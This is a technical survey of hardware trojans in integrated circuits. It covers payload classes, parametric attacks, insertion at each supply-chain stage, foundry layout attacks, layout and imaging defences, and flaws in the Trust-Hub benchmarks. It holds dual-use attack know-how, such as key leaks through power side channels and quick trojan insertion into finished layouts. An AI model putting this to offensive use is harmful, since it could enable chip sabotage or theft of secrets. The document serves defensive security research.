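Soll, Korak and colleagues (2014), in *EM-based detection of hardware trojans on FPGAs*, built a sequential denial-of-service trojan into an AES design on the same family of FPGAs that Lin's group used. They aimed to detect the trojan from its electromagnetic emissions, so the experiment is more about detection than about the damage such a trojan could cause.

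A corrupted chip keeps running but gives wrong results, as happens when the two-gate trojan flips net P. Restarting the chip restores its function, but not data it has already damaged. Corruption can be worse than a halt because it may go unnoticed. If a storage controller changes one digit in a thousand records, the errors could spread to every backup before anyone looks.

Owners can compare the results of several chips. King's group cites a theorem that a system needs 3m + 1 chips to tolerate m malicious ones, or four chips to tolerate one, if a malicious chip can send different answers to different chips. If all the chips report to one trusted voting circuit, 2m + 1 is enough, since the trojan-free chips then form a majority. Neither arrangement helps if all the chips come from the same batch and contain the same trojan, because they would all give the same wrong answer.

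The third possibility is permanent damage. Beaumont and colleagues include a complete and permanent shutdown among the possible effects of a trojan, but there is less evidence for it than for the other two. It is hard to demonstrate on an FPGA because the experimenter can normally remove the trojan by loading a new configuration. The nearest example is a trojan by Shiyanovskii and colleagues that, according to Becker and colleagues, changes the concentration of dopants so that the chip wears out sooner.

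All of these payloads can work without the attacker receiving anything back, though the attacker might have to rely on news reports to find out whether the attack worked.

### Thinner wires, slower gates and faster ageing

A degraded chip still does its job, but more slowly, less reliably or for a shorter time. An attacker at the foundry can cause this without adding any gates.

Thinning a wire has two effects. Its resistance rises, which slows the signals it carries, and the same current has to pass through less metal. Over time, a dense current pushes metal atoms along the wire until a gap opens, a process called electromigration. Engineers estimate the average time to failure with Black's equation:

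t = A × J⁻ⁿ × exp(E / kT)

J is the current density, T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant, and A, n and E depend on the metal and the process. The exponent n is often close to 2. Halving the wire's width doubles J, so the wire would last about a quarter as long at the same temperature. It would actually fail even sooner, because its higher resistance also makes it hotter.

Attackers can also slow gates by narrowing their transistors, which then carry less current and take longer to charge the wires they drive. Raising the threshold voltage has a similar effect. If a chain of gates takes 1.1 nanoseconds when the clock allows only 1, the owner can avoid errors by running the chip at about 900 MHz instead of 1 GHz, which reduces its performance by about a tenth.

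A customer would almost certainly notice a slowdown as large as the one in the chips from Ghandali's group. A 5 per cent slowdown would be much harder to recognise as an attack, because ordinary manufacturing also produces some slow chips.

Becker's group sees limited use for accelerated ageing because the attacker can't predict exactly when a chip will fail and can usually achieve only denial of service. Some copies might fail under warranty, and others might outlast their equipment. Ageing can also cause errors before a chip stops working, for example in the multipliers of a neural network chip.

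An attacker who thins a chip's wires or makes it age faster needs no further access to it. A slowed path may produce an error only with a particular input, voltage or clock speed. Both kinds of payload are useful mainly to someone who benefits from unreliable equipment, such as a rival manufacturer or a hostile state.

### Can a parametric change give an attacker new abilities?

According to a 2008 claim, parametric changes can only make a chip fail, not give it new abilities. This seems reasonable because a thinner wire still connects the same two points and a weaker transistor is still a transistor, so the chip should have the same functions in a degraded form.

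A counterexample would be a chip that works normally, has altered components but no added ones, and gives the attacker something an unaltered chip would not. Becker's random number generator meets all three conditions in theory. Its numbers pass the usual tests, but an attacker who knows about the altered transistors has far fewer possibilities to try when guessing them.

A second example in the same paper creates a side channel. Becker's group started with an AES circuit in a protected logic style that represents each bit by a pair of opposite signals and randomly swaps them, so that power use should reveal little about the data. They changed the dopants in two gates, which still give the right outputs but draw much more current for one combination of data, whether or not the signals are swapped.

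In simulated power measurements, the correct key had a correlation of 0.997 with the attacker's prediction. Becker's group also tried common power attacks that don't use knowledge of the trojan, and these did no better against the altered circuit than against the original. The group reports no manufactured chip for either example.

The 2019 chips from Ghandali's group fill part of that gap, since both leaked key material that they protected at normal speed. But they are not purely parametric, because they contain added delay gates. These gates only slow signals down, and Ghandali's group expects that altered transistors could do the same in other designs. This is plausible, and the FPGA version supports it, but nobody has yet confirmed it with these chips.

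A trojan that only causes rare errors can also help an attacker learn a secret. Ghandali, Becker and colleagues applied their slowed multiplier of 2016 to ECDH, a method that two parties use to agree on a secret key. In this type of attack, the attacker chooses inputs that cause a wrong multiplication, and so a failed exchange, only if a particular bit of the secret is 1. By repeating this with new inputs, the attacker can learn the secret one bit at a time.

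The claim is therefore wrong about what an attacker can do, though closer to the truth about what the trojan circuit itself can do. None of these parametric trojans can count to a trillion, recognise a packet or store new firmware, and a designer who wanted King's shadow mode would still need about 1,341 gates. A parametric change can remove a protection that the chip already has, or make an existing signal easier to measure. It could in principle disable a memory check by holding one gate's output constant, but the check would then be off for every program from power-up, and an ordinary test might reveal the fault.

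Becker's two example parametric trojans do not make chips fail early or run slowly, so a defender who treats parametric trojans only as a reliability problem would miss them.

### The payloads compared

The table compares the payloads by their size in the prototypes and by what happens after they activate. Sizes exclude the trigger where the experiment makes that possible.

| Payload | Size | Visibility once active | Can the owner undo it? | Return channel |
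|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak through outputs | 406 gates in IBM's simulation, including a counter | Wrong or unexpected data at the output | No, the secret is lost | The chip's normal output |
| Leak through power | From no added gates to 84 flip-flops | Outputs stay correct and power changes slightly | No, the secret is lost | Power measurements, usually taken near the chip |
| Privilege escalation | 959 to 1,341 gates, including triggers | Little in the hardware, but the intruder's software may leave traces | Partly, by reinstalling the software | Usually a network |
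| Halting or corruption | One gate can be enough | Obvious for a halt, possibly not for corruption | Often, by restarting, but damaged data stays damaged | None |
| Degradation | No added gates are necessary | Looks like a poor or worn-out chip | A slower clock can help with delay but can't repair wear | None |

The sizes are rough. An FPGA builds its logic from small lookup tables, so the design software had to convert these to get King's gate counts, and a flip-flop takes up as much room as several gates. Still, a payload's size has little to do with the harm it can cause. A single gate can halt a chip that contains a billion gates, although the largest payloads in the table give the attacker the most choice.

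The trojan stays in the chip even after its effect is undone. If an owner replaces a leaked key, the trojan can leak the new one. Reinstalling the operating system after King's login attack would remove any software the intruder had left behind, but the intruder could get back in by sending another packet.

For someone deciding what to defend, the most useful difference between payloads may be whether they need a return channel. Isolating a computer from networks makes it much harder to steal its data or take it over, but does almost nothing against a time bomb with a halting payload. A guarded building also protects against most of the power leaks in these experiments, because the attacker has to connect a probe or get close to the device.

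### From small prototypes to large chips

King's group expected their additions to make up a smaller share of a larger processor. This seems right, because the size of a backdoor trojan depends mainly on the backdoor and not on the rest of the chip. In a chip with a billion gates, 1,341 added gates would be about 0.00013 per cent. Many commercial processors also contain debugging circuits like those the group adapted, which could make a backdoor easier to add.

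Power leaks are harder to detect on a larger chip, because more activity hides the signal. From the formula above, the number of measurements needed grows with the square of the noise. With ten times the noise and the same payload, Lin's 20,000 traces would become 2 million, and the 25 million from the protected cipher would become 2.5 billion. A current step of 60 microamps is easy to see in a small test chip but is less than a millionth of the current in a processor that draws 100 amps. An attacker could enlarge the payload, but that would make it easier to find.

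FPGA prototypes leave out much of the difficulty of manufacturing. Ghandali's group notes that a researcher can change an FPGA design and retry it within minutes, while each new version of a chip takes at least several months and a lot of money. A foundry's timing data never matches the finished silicon perfectly, and a payload that relies on two signals being late together has little room for error. The group's problem with the input circuits arose only because manufactured chips were so much faster than FPGAs. Simulation also had not predicted that the current steps would come out at 60 microamps instead of 200.

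The experimenters also had unusually good access. King's group could read and change the whole processor's source code, which a dishonest foundry employee normally can't do. Becker's group considered it an open question whether a foundry could realistically add the trojans that researchers had written into source code, because the foundry would have to find space and connections for them in a finished layout.

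The people who built these trojans usually also tested them, using circuits for which they had clean versions. A customer with a large commercial chip seldom has a clean copy for comparison. King's group cited a cost of up to $250,000 and a week's work to recover the full circuit of a single chip, and the process destroys the chip.

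## What an attacker can insert at each stage of a chip's life

The engineers who built prototype Trojans could usually read and change the whole design. A real attacker has access to the design for only part of its life and in only one form, which limits the choice of triggers and payloads. Someone who writes RTL can add a counter in a few lines but can't set the width of a wire. A foundry employee can thin any wire, but only after working out which one to target.

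### Seven ways to divide trust

The possible attackers depend on whom the chip's owner or buyer trusts. Shakya and colleagues reduce the supply chain to three parties: the vendor of third-party IP, the developer who assembles the design, and the foundry. Each can be trusted or untrusted, which gives eight combinations. One has no attacker, and Shakya and colleagues label the other seven models A to G.

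| Model | IP vendor | Developer | Foundry | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Untrusted | Trusted | Trusted | A developer that buys ready-made blocks |
| B | Trusted | Trusted | Untrusted | A developer that sends its design to an outside foundry |
| C | Trusted | Untrusted | Trusted | A rogue employee or a compromised design tool |
| D | Untrusted | Untrusted | Untrusted | A customer who buys finished chips off the shelf |
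| E | Untrusted | Untrusted | Trusted | A trusted factory that receives a suspect design |
| F | Untrusted | Trusted | Untrusted | Most trusted design houses |
| G | Trusted | Untrusted | Untrusted | A company that writes its own blocks but hires others for the rest |

How useful a check is depends on the model. In model B, the developer can compare a finished chip with the layout, because the layout is trustworthy. In model G, the layout may already contain the trojan, so a perfect match would prove only that the foundry copied the layout. In model D, the customer has no trustworthy version of the design to compare the chip with.

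The models have no separate place for testers or distributors, although Shakya and colleagues include assembly in model B.

### Specification, code and bought-in blocks

An attacker who helps write the specification knows what the chip is for but has no gates or nets to work with yet. The attack has to be a harmful requirement, such as a maintenance command that switches off memory protection. Other engineers would then build the trojan, and testers would confirm that it works. The trigger can be anything the specification can describe, such as a command or a date, but it can't depend on rare net values. Researchers have paid little attention to this stage.

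Sisejkovic and colleagues discuss the virtual prototype, a software model of the chip that lets programmers start work before the hardware exists. A rogue employee could alter this model to hide a separately inserted trojan, so that the model doesn't show how the real chip will misbehave when it runs the attacker's software.

At the RTL stage, an attacker can read the signal names and knows what each part does. Counters, sequence recognisers and payloads that grant extra privileges are easy to write, and King's group needed only 117 lines for its hidden firmware. The attacker doesn't know which gates the synthesis software will choose or how long the wires will be, so a trojan that depends on a slightly late signal is hardly feasible. Colleagues may also read the code and notice the trojan.

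A vendor of third-party IP knows its own block completely but almost nothing about the rest of the chip. Its trigger has to use either data that reaches the block, such as packets in a network controller, or a counter inside the block. The payload can leak or corrupt any data that passes through the block, and it could do far more if the block can read the chip's main memory.

Maragkou and Jantsch write that when the buyer sends the vendor a list of requirements and gets back a block with the vendor's own specification, only the buyer's list is trustworthy. The buyer can't see inside most blocks, so tests can confirm that a block does what the buyer asked for but can't rule out that it also does something else.

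### Design tools and cell libraries

Design software has access to the whole design, but an attacker who compromises the software has to write the attack before seeing that design. Sisejkovic and colleagues list text editors, code generators, and synthesis and layout tools as possible carriers, and note that such an attack needs a high level of automation. The tool would have to recognise a familiar structure, such as the privilege bit of a well-known processor, or pick a net at random. Maragkou and Jantsch mention published attacks whose trigger acts during the design process, so the circuit contains no trigger signal for a detector to find.

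An owner can guard against some of this with an equivalence checker, software that proves whether two versions of a design behave the same way. A checker from a different company than the synthesis tool could expose gates that the tool added.

A compromised cell library can get around that check. In a July 2026 study, Saravanan and colleagues hid a small sequence detector inside standard cells. An altered cell works normally until a rare combination of its inputs has occurred in a set sequence, and then it produces the wrong output.

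The experiments used a 45-nanometre library and four designs. Altering 20 cells enlarged a 1,990-gate serial port by 3.63 per cent and a 160,756-gate encryption circuit by 0.05 per cent. Altering 100 cells in a 7,309-gate hashing circuit added about 11.5 per cent to its area and 9 per cent to its power.

Two machine-learning detectors, an equivalence checker and software that aims its tests at rare values all failed to expose the trojans. The detectors and the checker could not have found them, because they examine the netlist, which is identical to the clean one. Comparing each cell's internal layout with a trusted copy might well have worked, but Saravanan and colleagues did not test this. They worked entirely in design software and made no chip.

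The attacker in the experiment also knows more than a library vendor normally would. The software chooses which cells to alter by calculating how often each input combination occurs in the finished netlist. A vendor who supplies the library before synthesis doesn't have that netlist. The vendor could alter one type of cell and hope that the tools use it somewhere useful, but then every copy of that cell would contain the trojan, and the added area could be much larger than in the experiment. The attack is more realistic for a vendor with an accomplice in the design team, or for a foundry that supplies the library and later receives the layout.

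### The external design house

An external design house can calculate which nets rarely take a particular value, and it places every gate, so it doesn't have to fit a trojan into leftover space. Nearly every class of trigger and payload is feasible here. Yang and colleagues point out that even A2, which they designed as a foundry attack, would be easier to insert at this stage.

The design house often adds an interface that lets engineers watch signals inside the chip while it runs. According to Sisejkovic and colleagues, companies often encrypt or destroy this interface after testing so that it can't leak data. A dishonest design house could keep its own access to the interface, and an investigator might find it hard to tell this from carelessness.

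The size of commercial netlists also helps an attacker. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* describes software that inserts trojan-like patterns into netlists with hundreds of thousands of nets or more. Representative machine-learning detectors, which treat the netlist as a graph of connected gates, failed to find the patterns. The patterns do not change the chip's visible functions, so they can test detectors but are not working trojans.

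### Three tasks for a dishonest foundry

A foundry receives a finished layout and usually has about three months to return chips. Its employees see every shape but no signal names or code. They can't enlarge the chip without the customer noticing, and moving existing gates to make room for a Trojan could upset the design's timing and delay the order.

*An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) divides the insertion of extra gates into three tasks. The attacker has to find empty space for the gates, wire the trojan together, and connect it to a security-critical net, such as the one that carries a processor's privilege bit. The paper's software measures how hard each task is on a given layout.

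Trippel and colleagues assess the first task, placing the trojan, by looking at the grid of sites that hold a layout's cells. Designers typically fill only 60 to 70 per cent of the sites, because the wires need room. Trippel and colleagues call placement trivial if one group of adjacent free sites can hold the whole trojan. Placement is difficult if the attacker has to split the trojan among several groups, which also makes the wiring between its parts longer, and impossible if there are too few free sites in total.

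To measure access to a critical net, the software calculates how much of the wire's surface other wires and components block. A wire has six sides, of which four face its own layer and two face the layers above and below, so the overall blockage is:

b = (2/3) × b(same layer) + (1/3) × b(adjacent layers)

If 60 per cent of a wire's same-layer sides and 30 per cent of its top and bottom were blocked, it would score 50 per cent. An attacker needs only one open point, so any score below 100 per cent leaves a possible connection.

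The third measurement is the distance from a gap to an open point on the net, which matters because a long wire delays its signal. For a trojan that has to keep pace with the chip's clock, Trippel and colleagues count a connection as usable only if it is no more than three standard deviations longer than the average wire in the design.

They applied these measurements to four trojans.

| Trojan | Cells | Sites | Must keep pace with the clock? |
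|---|---|---|---|
| A2 with its analog trigger | 2 | 20 | No |
| A digital version of A2 | 91 | 1,444 | Yes |
| Privilege escalation | 25 | 342 | Yes |
| Key leak | 187 | 2,553 | Yes |

In the first experiment, they laid out the OR1200 processor in 60 different ways for a 45-nanometre process, varying the density, the clock speed and the time allowed for signals to change. Raising the density to 90 per cent reduced the number of large gaps but did not remove them all. Changing the other two settings helped only in some cases.

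Density can't stop the smallest trojans. A layout with 100,000 sites and a density of 65 per cent has 35,000 free sites, enough in total for 13 of the key-leaking trojans or 1,750 copies of A2. A density of 90 per cent still leaves enough for three key-leaking trojans or 500 copies of A2, although the free sites may be scattered.

The second experiment tested a more selective defence, which fills the gaps nearest to the critical wires with cells whose removal a tester could detect. Trippel and colleagues compared protected and unprotected layouts of the processor, an encryption circuit and a signal-processing circuit. The defence made attacks harder, but gaps remained near the edges of the layouts. A2 can use a distant gap because its analog trigger doesn't have to meet the clock's timing limits. Across the study, even the effective defences left tens to thousands of usable pairings of a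 gap with a critical wire.

These counts include every place where a trojan would fit, but nobody built one in each place. They also rest on the assumption that the attacker already knows which nets are critical. Without an accomplice on the design team, finding those nets could take longer than the other tasks.

*T-TER* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019), from the same group, protects the wires instead of the gaps. It surrounds critical wires with guard wires, which an attacker would have to cut or move to make a connection. A tester can send a pulse down a guard wire and look for changes in its reflection. In the evaluation, the guard wires stopped A2 with an overhead of about 1 per cent. The defence works only if the designers know in advance which wires an attacker will target, and a payload that only halts the chip has many more possible targets than one that gives the attacker extra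 privileges.

Evidence from a more recent manufacturing process supports the same conclusion. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which 23 designers in four teams tried to protect 7-nanometre layouts from three attackers. Even the most carefully optimised layouts had some weaknesses that the attackers could exploit. The contest took place before manufacture, so it doesn't show whether the resulting trojans would work in silicon.

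### Two trojans that reached silicon

Yang's group manufactured A2 in a 65-nanometre process. They assumed an attacker who has only the layout file, can't move any part of the design and doesn't know which tests the customer will run. They chose a wire that seldom switches when a processor runs normal software but switches quickly under a program written for the purpose.

The trigger has a small capacitor and a larger main one. Each time the wire switches on, the two share their charge, and the voltage on the main capacitor rises by:

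ΔV = C₁ × (V − V₀) / (C₁ + C₂)

C₁ and C₂ are the capacitances of the small and main capacitors, V is the supply voltage and V₀ is the voltage already on the main capacitor. If C₂ were nine times C₁, each step would close a tenth of the remaining gap between V₀ and V, and seven steps would bring the voltage to just over half the supply, assuming no charge leaked.

The capacitor always leaks some charge, and the trigger depends on this. If the wire switches too slowly, the capacitor loses charge as fast as it gains it and never reaches the firing voltage. A digital counter of cache misses would eventually fire however slowly the misses came, but in A2's trigger the charge from old events leaks away. A longer test is therefore not much more likely to set it off unless it happens to include a burst of the right activity. In the manufactured chips, a varied set of ordinary programs did not activate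 the trojan, but the attacker's program did, without special privileges.

Capacitance and leakage vary from chip to chip and with temperature and voltage, which makes the trigger less reliable for the attacker. A trigger that requires very fast switching might never fire in some chips, and one that accepts slower switching might fire by accident.

The second trojan is closer to ordinary digital design. In *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, Perez and Pagliarini built the key-leaking ring oscillator whose current steps were visible on an ammeter. They laid out four encryption circuits for a 65-nanometre process, as the victim would, and then attacked them as a foundry employee with only the finished layouts. A standard feature of commercial layout software, intended for late corrections, let them add the trojans without redoing the layouts. They estimated that the whole attack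 takes a little over one hour, and it succeeded in every chip they tested.

The trigger is the signal that marks the end of an encryption. The trojan therefore acts after every encryption, and a test for rare values won't detect the trigger because the signal is extremely common. The trojan leaks a 128-bit key in 64 steps of two bits each.

Becker's group left open whether a foundry could realistically fit trojans into a finished layout. These two chips show that it can for small trojans at 65 nanometres. Perez and Pagliarini assume, however, that the attacker can recognise an encryption circuit by its regular structure. That is plausible for a common cipher but much less so for an unfamiliar design. They consider it trivial for an expert to recover a list of gates from the layout. Working out what the gates are for is harder, and Sisejkovic and colleagues report that the available tools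 automate only part of that work.

A parametric trojan needs no empty space, but it can't contain a counter or a sequence recogniser.

An attacker at an FPGA foundry faces an additional problem, because the customer decides what the circuit will do only after the chip leaves the factory. Shakya and colleagues write that the attacker can either spread triggers across the chip, hoping the customer's design will use some of them, or attack something every design needs, such as the clock circuits. They also suggest a payload that turns an input port into an output, which could draw enough current to destroy the chip. An FPGA trojan could also leak the customer's design.

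### Comparing a chip with its layout

An owner who trusts the layout can take a sample chip apart, photograph it layer by layer and compare the images with the layout file. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this in 2023 on four chips with 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre features. One team made small changes to the layouts as stand-ins for trojans, and the other looked for every difference between the layout files and electron-microscope images of the manufactured chips.

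The abstract posted by the cryptology association IACR (2022) describes the results as grounds for optimism about finding trojans. But the researchers missed some changes on the smallest chips, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. Team member Steffen Becker thought machine learning could probably improve the method enough to catch those changes. Advanced processors have much smaller features than any of these four chips, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on such processors.

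The comparison destroys the sample, so the owner has to assume that the other chips are the same. That assumption is reasonable if the foundry altered the masks, since every chip made from them will have the same change, but weaker if an attacker altered only some batches or swapped devices later. The method also can't detect a trojan that was already in the layout, including any from a dishonest IP vendor, and it would miss an altered standard cell if the library's own layout was the reference.

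### Testing, packaging and distribution

A dishonest tester can hide a trojan but can't insert one, because the circuit is already in silicon and the tester can't add gates or move wires. To hide a trojan, the tester can leave out a test pattern that would set off the trigger, ignore a wrong output or report a suspicious power measurement as normal. A tester who also loads secret keys into the chips could steal the keys, but this wouldn't change the circuit.

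A trojan can be much easier to hide if the attacker has an accomplice in testing. Yang's group needed an elaborate trigger because it assumed an honest party would test the chips with patterns the attacker didn't know. A foundry that runs the production tests itself could use a much simpler trigger, at least until the customer ran its own tests.

Packaging firms can't change the logic on the chip either, but they can alter what surrounds it. Sisejkovic and colleagues mention tampering with the pins, building in an antenna, or adding another piece of malicious hardware. An added chip could contain any digital trigger. It would have access only to the signals that pass through the package, so it could block or copy data at the pins but couldn't reach a privilege bit inside the processor.

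An attacker who swaps devices during distribution needs a source of altered chips. Shakya and colleagues suggest that someone could reverse-engineer a clean chip and have a version with a trojan made, which is expensive because it amounts to a second chip project. But the distributor knows the customer's name and address, which most attackers at earlier stages don't, so a swapped device can be sent to a single target, such as a ministry. A trojan in a bought-in block may instead reach a million people of no interest to the attacker.

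### Early insertion or a dishonest foundry?

Maragkou and Jantsch argue that the earlier an attacker inserts a trojan, the less it costs and the more systems it affects. One infected block can end up in many designs, whereas a trojan inserted at the foundry fits a single design, which the attacker has to reverse-engineer at considerable expense.

Sisejkovic and colleagues put numbers on a similar comparison. They score the effort E of inserting a trojan that is specific to a design, and its impact I, as:

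E = κ / τ and I = τ × δ

Here κ is the difficulty of understanding the design, which rises from 1 for RTL through 3 for a layout to 5 for a finished device. τ is 1 if the environment is trusted and 2 if it isn't, and δ is 2 if the attacker has direct access to the design and 1 otherwise. A foundry employee who alters a layout therefore scores 3/2 = 1.5 for effort and 2 × 2 = 4 for impact.

| Attack | Effort | Impact |
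|---|---|---|
| Owner's employee alters the RTL | 1 | 2 |
| Owner integrates an infected RTL block | 1 | 1 |
| Design house's employee alters the RTL | 0.5 | 4 |
| Design house's employee alters the netlist | 1 | 4 |
| Foundry employee alters the layout | 1.5 | 4 |
| Foundry employee alters dopants | 2 | 4 |
| Assembly worker alters the package | 2 | 2 |
| Equipment maker swaps the device | 2.5 | 2 |

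They conclude that external design houses and foundries pose the greatest threat, and they rank design houses that work on RTL highest. This ranking follows largely from how they set up the scores. The same infected RTL block has an impact of 1 if the owner integrates it and 2 if a design house does. The calculation also omits the number of products that contain the block, although that number is central to Maragkou and Jantsch's argument.

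There are stronger reasons than these scores to worry about foundries. A chip's owner can write its own blocks or change vendors, but building its own factory for 3-nanometre chips would cost an estimated $15 billion to $20 billion. In 2019, Trippel and colleagues counted only three companies that could make chips at the 10- and 7-nanometre level. The US government named untrusted foundries as the supply chain's most significant weakness in 2005. Foundry trojans also go through fewer checks. Engineers simulate and review RTL for months, but few customers can inspect the sealed chip that the foundry returns.

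Perez and Pagliarini needed an hour for their attack, which weakens the claim that foundry attacks are expensive, at least for a small trojan in a recognisable circuit. But the defender also has an advantage at this stage, because there is a trustworthy layout to compare against, which a company that buys a locked block doesn't have.

Early insertion therefore suits an attacker who wants a flexible payload in many products, while a foundry attack suits one who wants to target a particular chip and can't get anyone into the design team. For a company in model F, which buys blocks and outsources manufacture, the bought-in blocks deserve at least as much attention and money as the foundry, even though research focuses on foundries.

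Attackers might also work together. Sisejkovic and colleagues describe a plot in which an employee of the owner reveals that a processor will control an aircraft, the design house adds a trojan that halts the processor on a radio signal, the assembly firm mounts the antenna, and someone at the aircraft maker installs the chip in the chosen plane. They suggest that such cooperation may be more likely than a lone attack, since nobody has to do everything. But each extra participant could make a mistake or confess, so a smaller conspiracy seems more plausible, such as a designer telling a foundry employee which net carries the privilege bit.

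### Triggers and payloads by stage

The table covers an attacker who works alone. "Scenario" in the last column means that the cited researchers describe the attack but do not demonstrate it.

| Stage | Feasible triggers | Feasible payloads | Parametric changes | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | A command, date or other stated condition | Extra privileges, leaks, shutdown | No | Scenario |
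| RTL design | Combinational and sequential | Nearly all functional payloads | Hardly | Processor on an FPGA |
| Third-party IP | Combinational and sequential, from signals that reach the block | Leaks or corruption of the block's data, more if it can read memory | Only in hard blocks | Scenario, with the same methods as RTL |
| Design tools | Combinational and sequential, if the tool can insert them automatically | Depends on what the tool recognises | Possible in layout tools | Published attacks during the design process |
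| Cell library | Sequences at the inputs of one cell | Wrong output from that cell | Yes | Simulation at 45 nm |
| Layout at a design house | All, including analog | All | Yes | Trojan-like patterns in large netlists |
| Fabrication | Small digital triggers, analog triggers or none | Leaks, extra privileges, shutdown, degradation | Yes, including dopants | Working chips at 65 nm |
| Testing | None | None, but can hide a trojan | No | Scenario |
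| Packaging | Radio signals, or any trigger in an added chip | Leaks or blocked signals at the pins | No | Scenario |
| Distribution | Any that the substitute device contains | Any that the substitute device contains | Only in the substitute | Scenario |

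## How often each class appears in benchmark collections and in fielded chips

A list of feasible attacks does not show how common each one is. Benchmark collections, which are test circuits that researchers build for one another, contain many thousands of trojans, nearly all inserted at the design stage. No trojan appears to have been publicly confirmed in a fielded chip.

### The Trust-Hub count of 2017

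Shakya and colleagues counted the Trust-Hub benchmarks under each attribute of their taxonomy. Their figures for five of the six attributes were as follows.

| Attribute | Benchmarks in each class | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion phase | Design 80; fabrication 8; specification, testing, and assembly and package 0 | 88 |
| Abstraction level | Register-transfer 51; gate 25; layout 12; system, development environment and physical 0 | 88 |
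| Activation | Triggered 79; always on 11 | 90 |
| Effect | Change functionality 35; denial of service 34; leak information 24; degrade performance 3 | 96 |
| Location | Processor 51; I/O 4; power supply 2; clock grid 2; memory 0 | 59 |

About 91 per cent of the trojans enter at the design phase. None enter at testing, which is reasonable because a tester can't add a trojan to a finished chip. The specification, packaging and memory classes also have none, and these are gaps in coverage.

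The sums differ because some benchmarks belong to more than one class and others have no entry under an attribute. For example, a trojan that stops a serial port from sending could count under both changed functionality and denial of service. If all 88 benchmarks have at least one effect, eight of the 96 effect entries are repeats. Location has only 59 entries, so at least 29 benchmarks, including the serial ports, have no location entry.

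The table's activation counts add up to 90, but its printed total is 88, and Shakya and colleagues write in the text that the website has 91 benchmarks. They do not reconcile these figures. Double counting can't easily explain the sum of 90, because a trojan that waits for a trigger is not always on. The collection was still growing, so they may have updated the text and some rows of the table but not the others.

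The text also gives a version of the Ethernet controller with narrowed power lines as its example for the power supply class, but the table doesn't list that version there. Errors of this size hardly affect the count of 80 design trojans, but they matter for a class with two or three members.

### Growth since 2017

Cruz and colleagues put the collection at 96 benchmarks in 2022. A year later, Krieg (2023), in *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB*, counted 106, of which 59 are in RTL, 39 are netlists and 8 are layouts. Exactly half of the 106 are versions of an AES encryption circuit or an RS232 serial port. (Two of the entries, called TRIT, seem to be whole suites of generated circuits, so the number of separate files is probably higher.)

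The layouts all contain parametric trojans, either in the Ethernet controller or in MultPyramid, a circuit whose function is undocumented. All eight fabrication benchmarks in 2017 used the same two designs, so this class has apparently not grown. Researchers also hardly use these benchmarks. Krieg's search for MultPyramid in the IEEE's online library returned three results, none of which reported an experiment with it.

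A lack of clean versions may be one reason. Shakya and colleagues note that one of the Ethernet layouts comes with a clean netlist but no clean layout. Anyone testing a method of checking a foundry's work would first have to produce the reference layout.

### Benchmarks that do not work as trojans

Krieg also checked whether the benchmarks work. To pass, a benchmark must behave as its documentation describes, do harm that an attacker can trigger, stay hidden during design, and survive synthesis. Only three of the 83 functional benchmarks in the study met all four conditions.

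AES-T800 shows a common failure. Its trigger is meant to start leaking the key after a sequence of four inputs, and it did so when Krieg simulated the RTL. After synthesis, the trigger came on as soon as the circuit left reset, because the code describes latches, which can change whenever their inputs do, instead of flip-flops, which change only on a clock edge. A trojan from the "triggered" class therefore behaved like an always-on one. The leak also depends on the buyer of the block connecting an extra output, which is unlikely.

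Many of the netlist benchmarks have the opposite problem, a trigger that can't fire. Their trigger inputs come from nets that production tests can't reach, and some of these nets may never take the required values together. Krieg searched for inputs that would fire the triggers using a SAT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, and in almost every case it found none. Krieg also couldn't confirm that the serial-port benchmarks T1000 to T2000 work, so the published trigger probabilities for two of them, T1200 and T1700, may describe events that never happen.

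Three out of 83 is a harsh score, though. Krieg counts extra source files and clumsy code against a benchmark because a buyer might notice them. About ten of the serial-port trojans work but fail the test because the clean port they alter can't send data. A trojan that would not survive synthesis can still be useful for a tool that only reads RTL. The faults matter much more for methods that try to activate a trigger, which cannot succeed if the trigger can never fire.

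### Rare nets, reused circuits and what detectors learn

Shakya and colleagues used software to find promising places for trojans and then inserted them by hand. For RTL, they calculated how hard it is to make a line of code run:

H = (U₀ − L₀ + 1) / (U − L + 1)

L₀ and U₀ are the lowest and highest values a control signal can take, and L and U are the lowest and highest values that let the line run. If a signal has 256 possible values and only four let the line run, H is 256/4, or 64. The highest H was 64 in a small test circuit called b01 and 440,000 in the larger b05.

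For netlists, random inputs were applied to find nets with a probability below a threshold such as 0.0001. Software picked trigger inputs at random from these nets and checked that the trigger could fire. That check makes Krieg's results surprising. A person then connected the trigger to a payload.

This procedure builds one assumption about the attacker into the data. A detector trained on this data could learn to look for rare nets, and it might then miss a trojan like the one Perez and Pagliarini manufactured, which acts after every encryption. It might also flag harmless circuits, because test circuits and the gates that switch off idle clocks also have very low activity (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2026, *ADVERSARIAL*).

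Reuse of host circuits may be a bigger problem. In *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained the same detectors on 16 netlists from five host circuits and changed only which gates they held back for testing. The scores below are F1 values, which combine the share of trojan gates found with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1.

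| Gates held back for testing | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| A random tenth of all gates | 0.914 | 0.946 |
| One whole netlist | 0.636 | 0.732 |
| Every version of one host circuit | 0.460 | 0.464 |

When the test set is a random tenth of the data, the detector has already trained on nearly the same circuit. Four of the five hosts appear in several versions, and 46,626 of their 46,628 benign gates share a name with a gate in another version. The detector can therefore score high partly because it trained on other versions of the same host.

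The drop occurred in all five host families, but five are too few for this agreement to be significant at the customary 0.05 level. If the direction were random, all five would agree with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. Xiao and colleagues therefore make no claim about circuits in general.

Their results also reduce the concern about rare nets. A random forest that used only measures of activity scored 0.064 on unseen hosts, while one that used only the shape of the surrounding circuit scored 0.544. These detectors evidently depended much more on structure than on rarity. That may be partly because the simulation recorded only 65,536 observations of each net, too few to measure the rarest values well.

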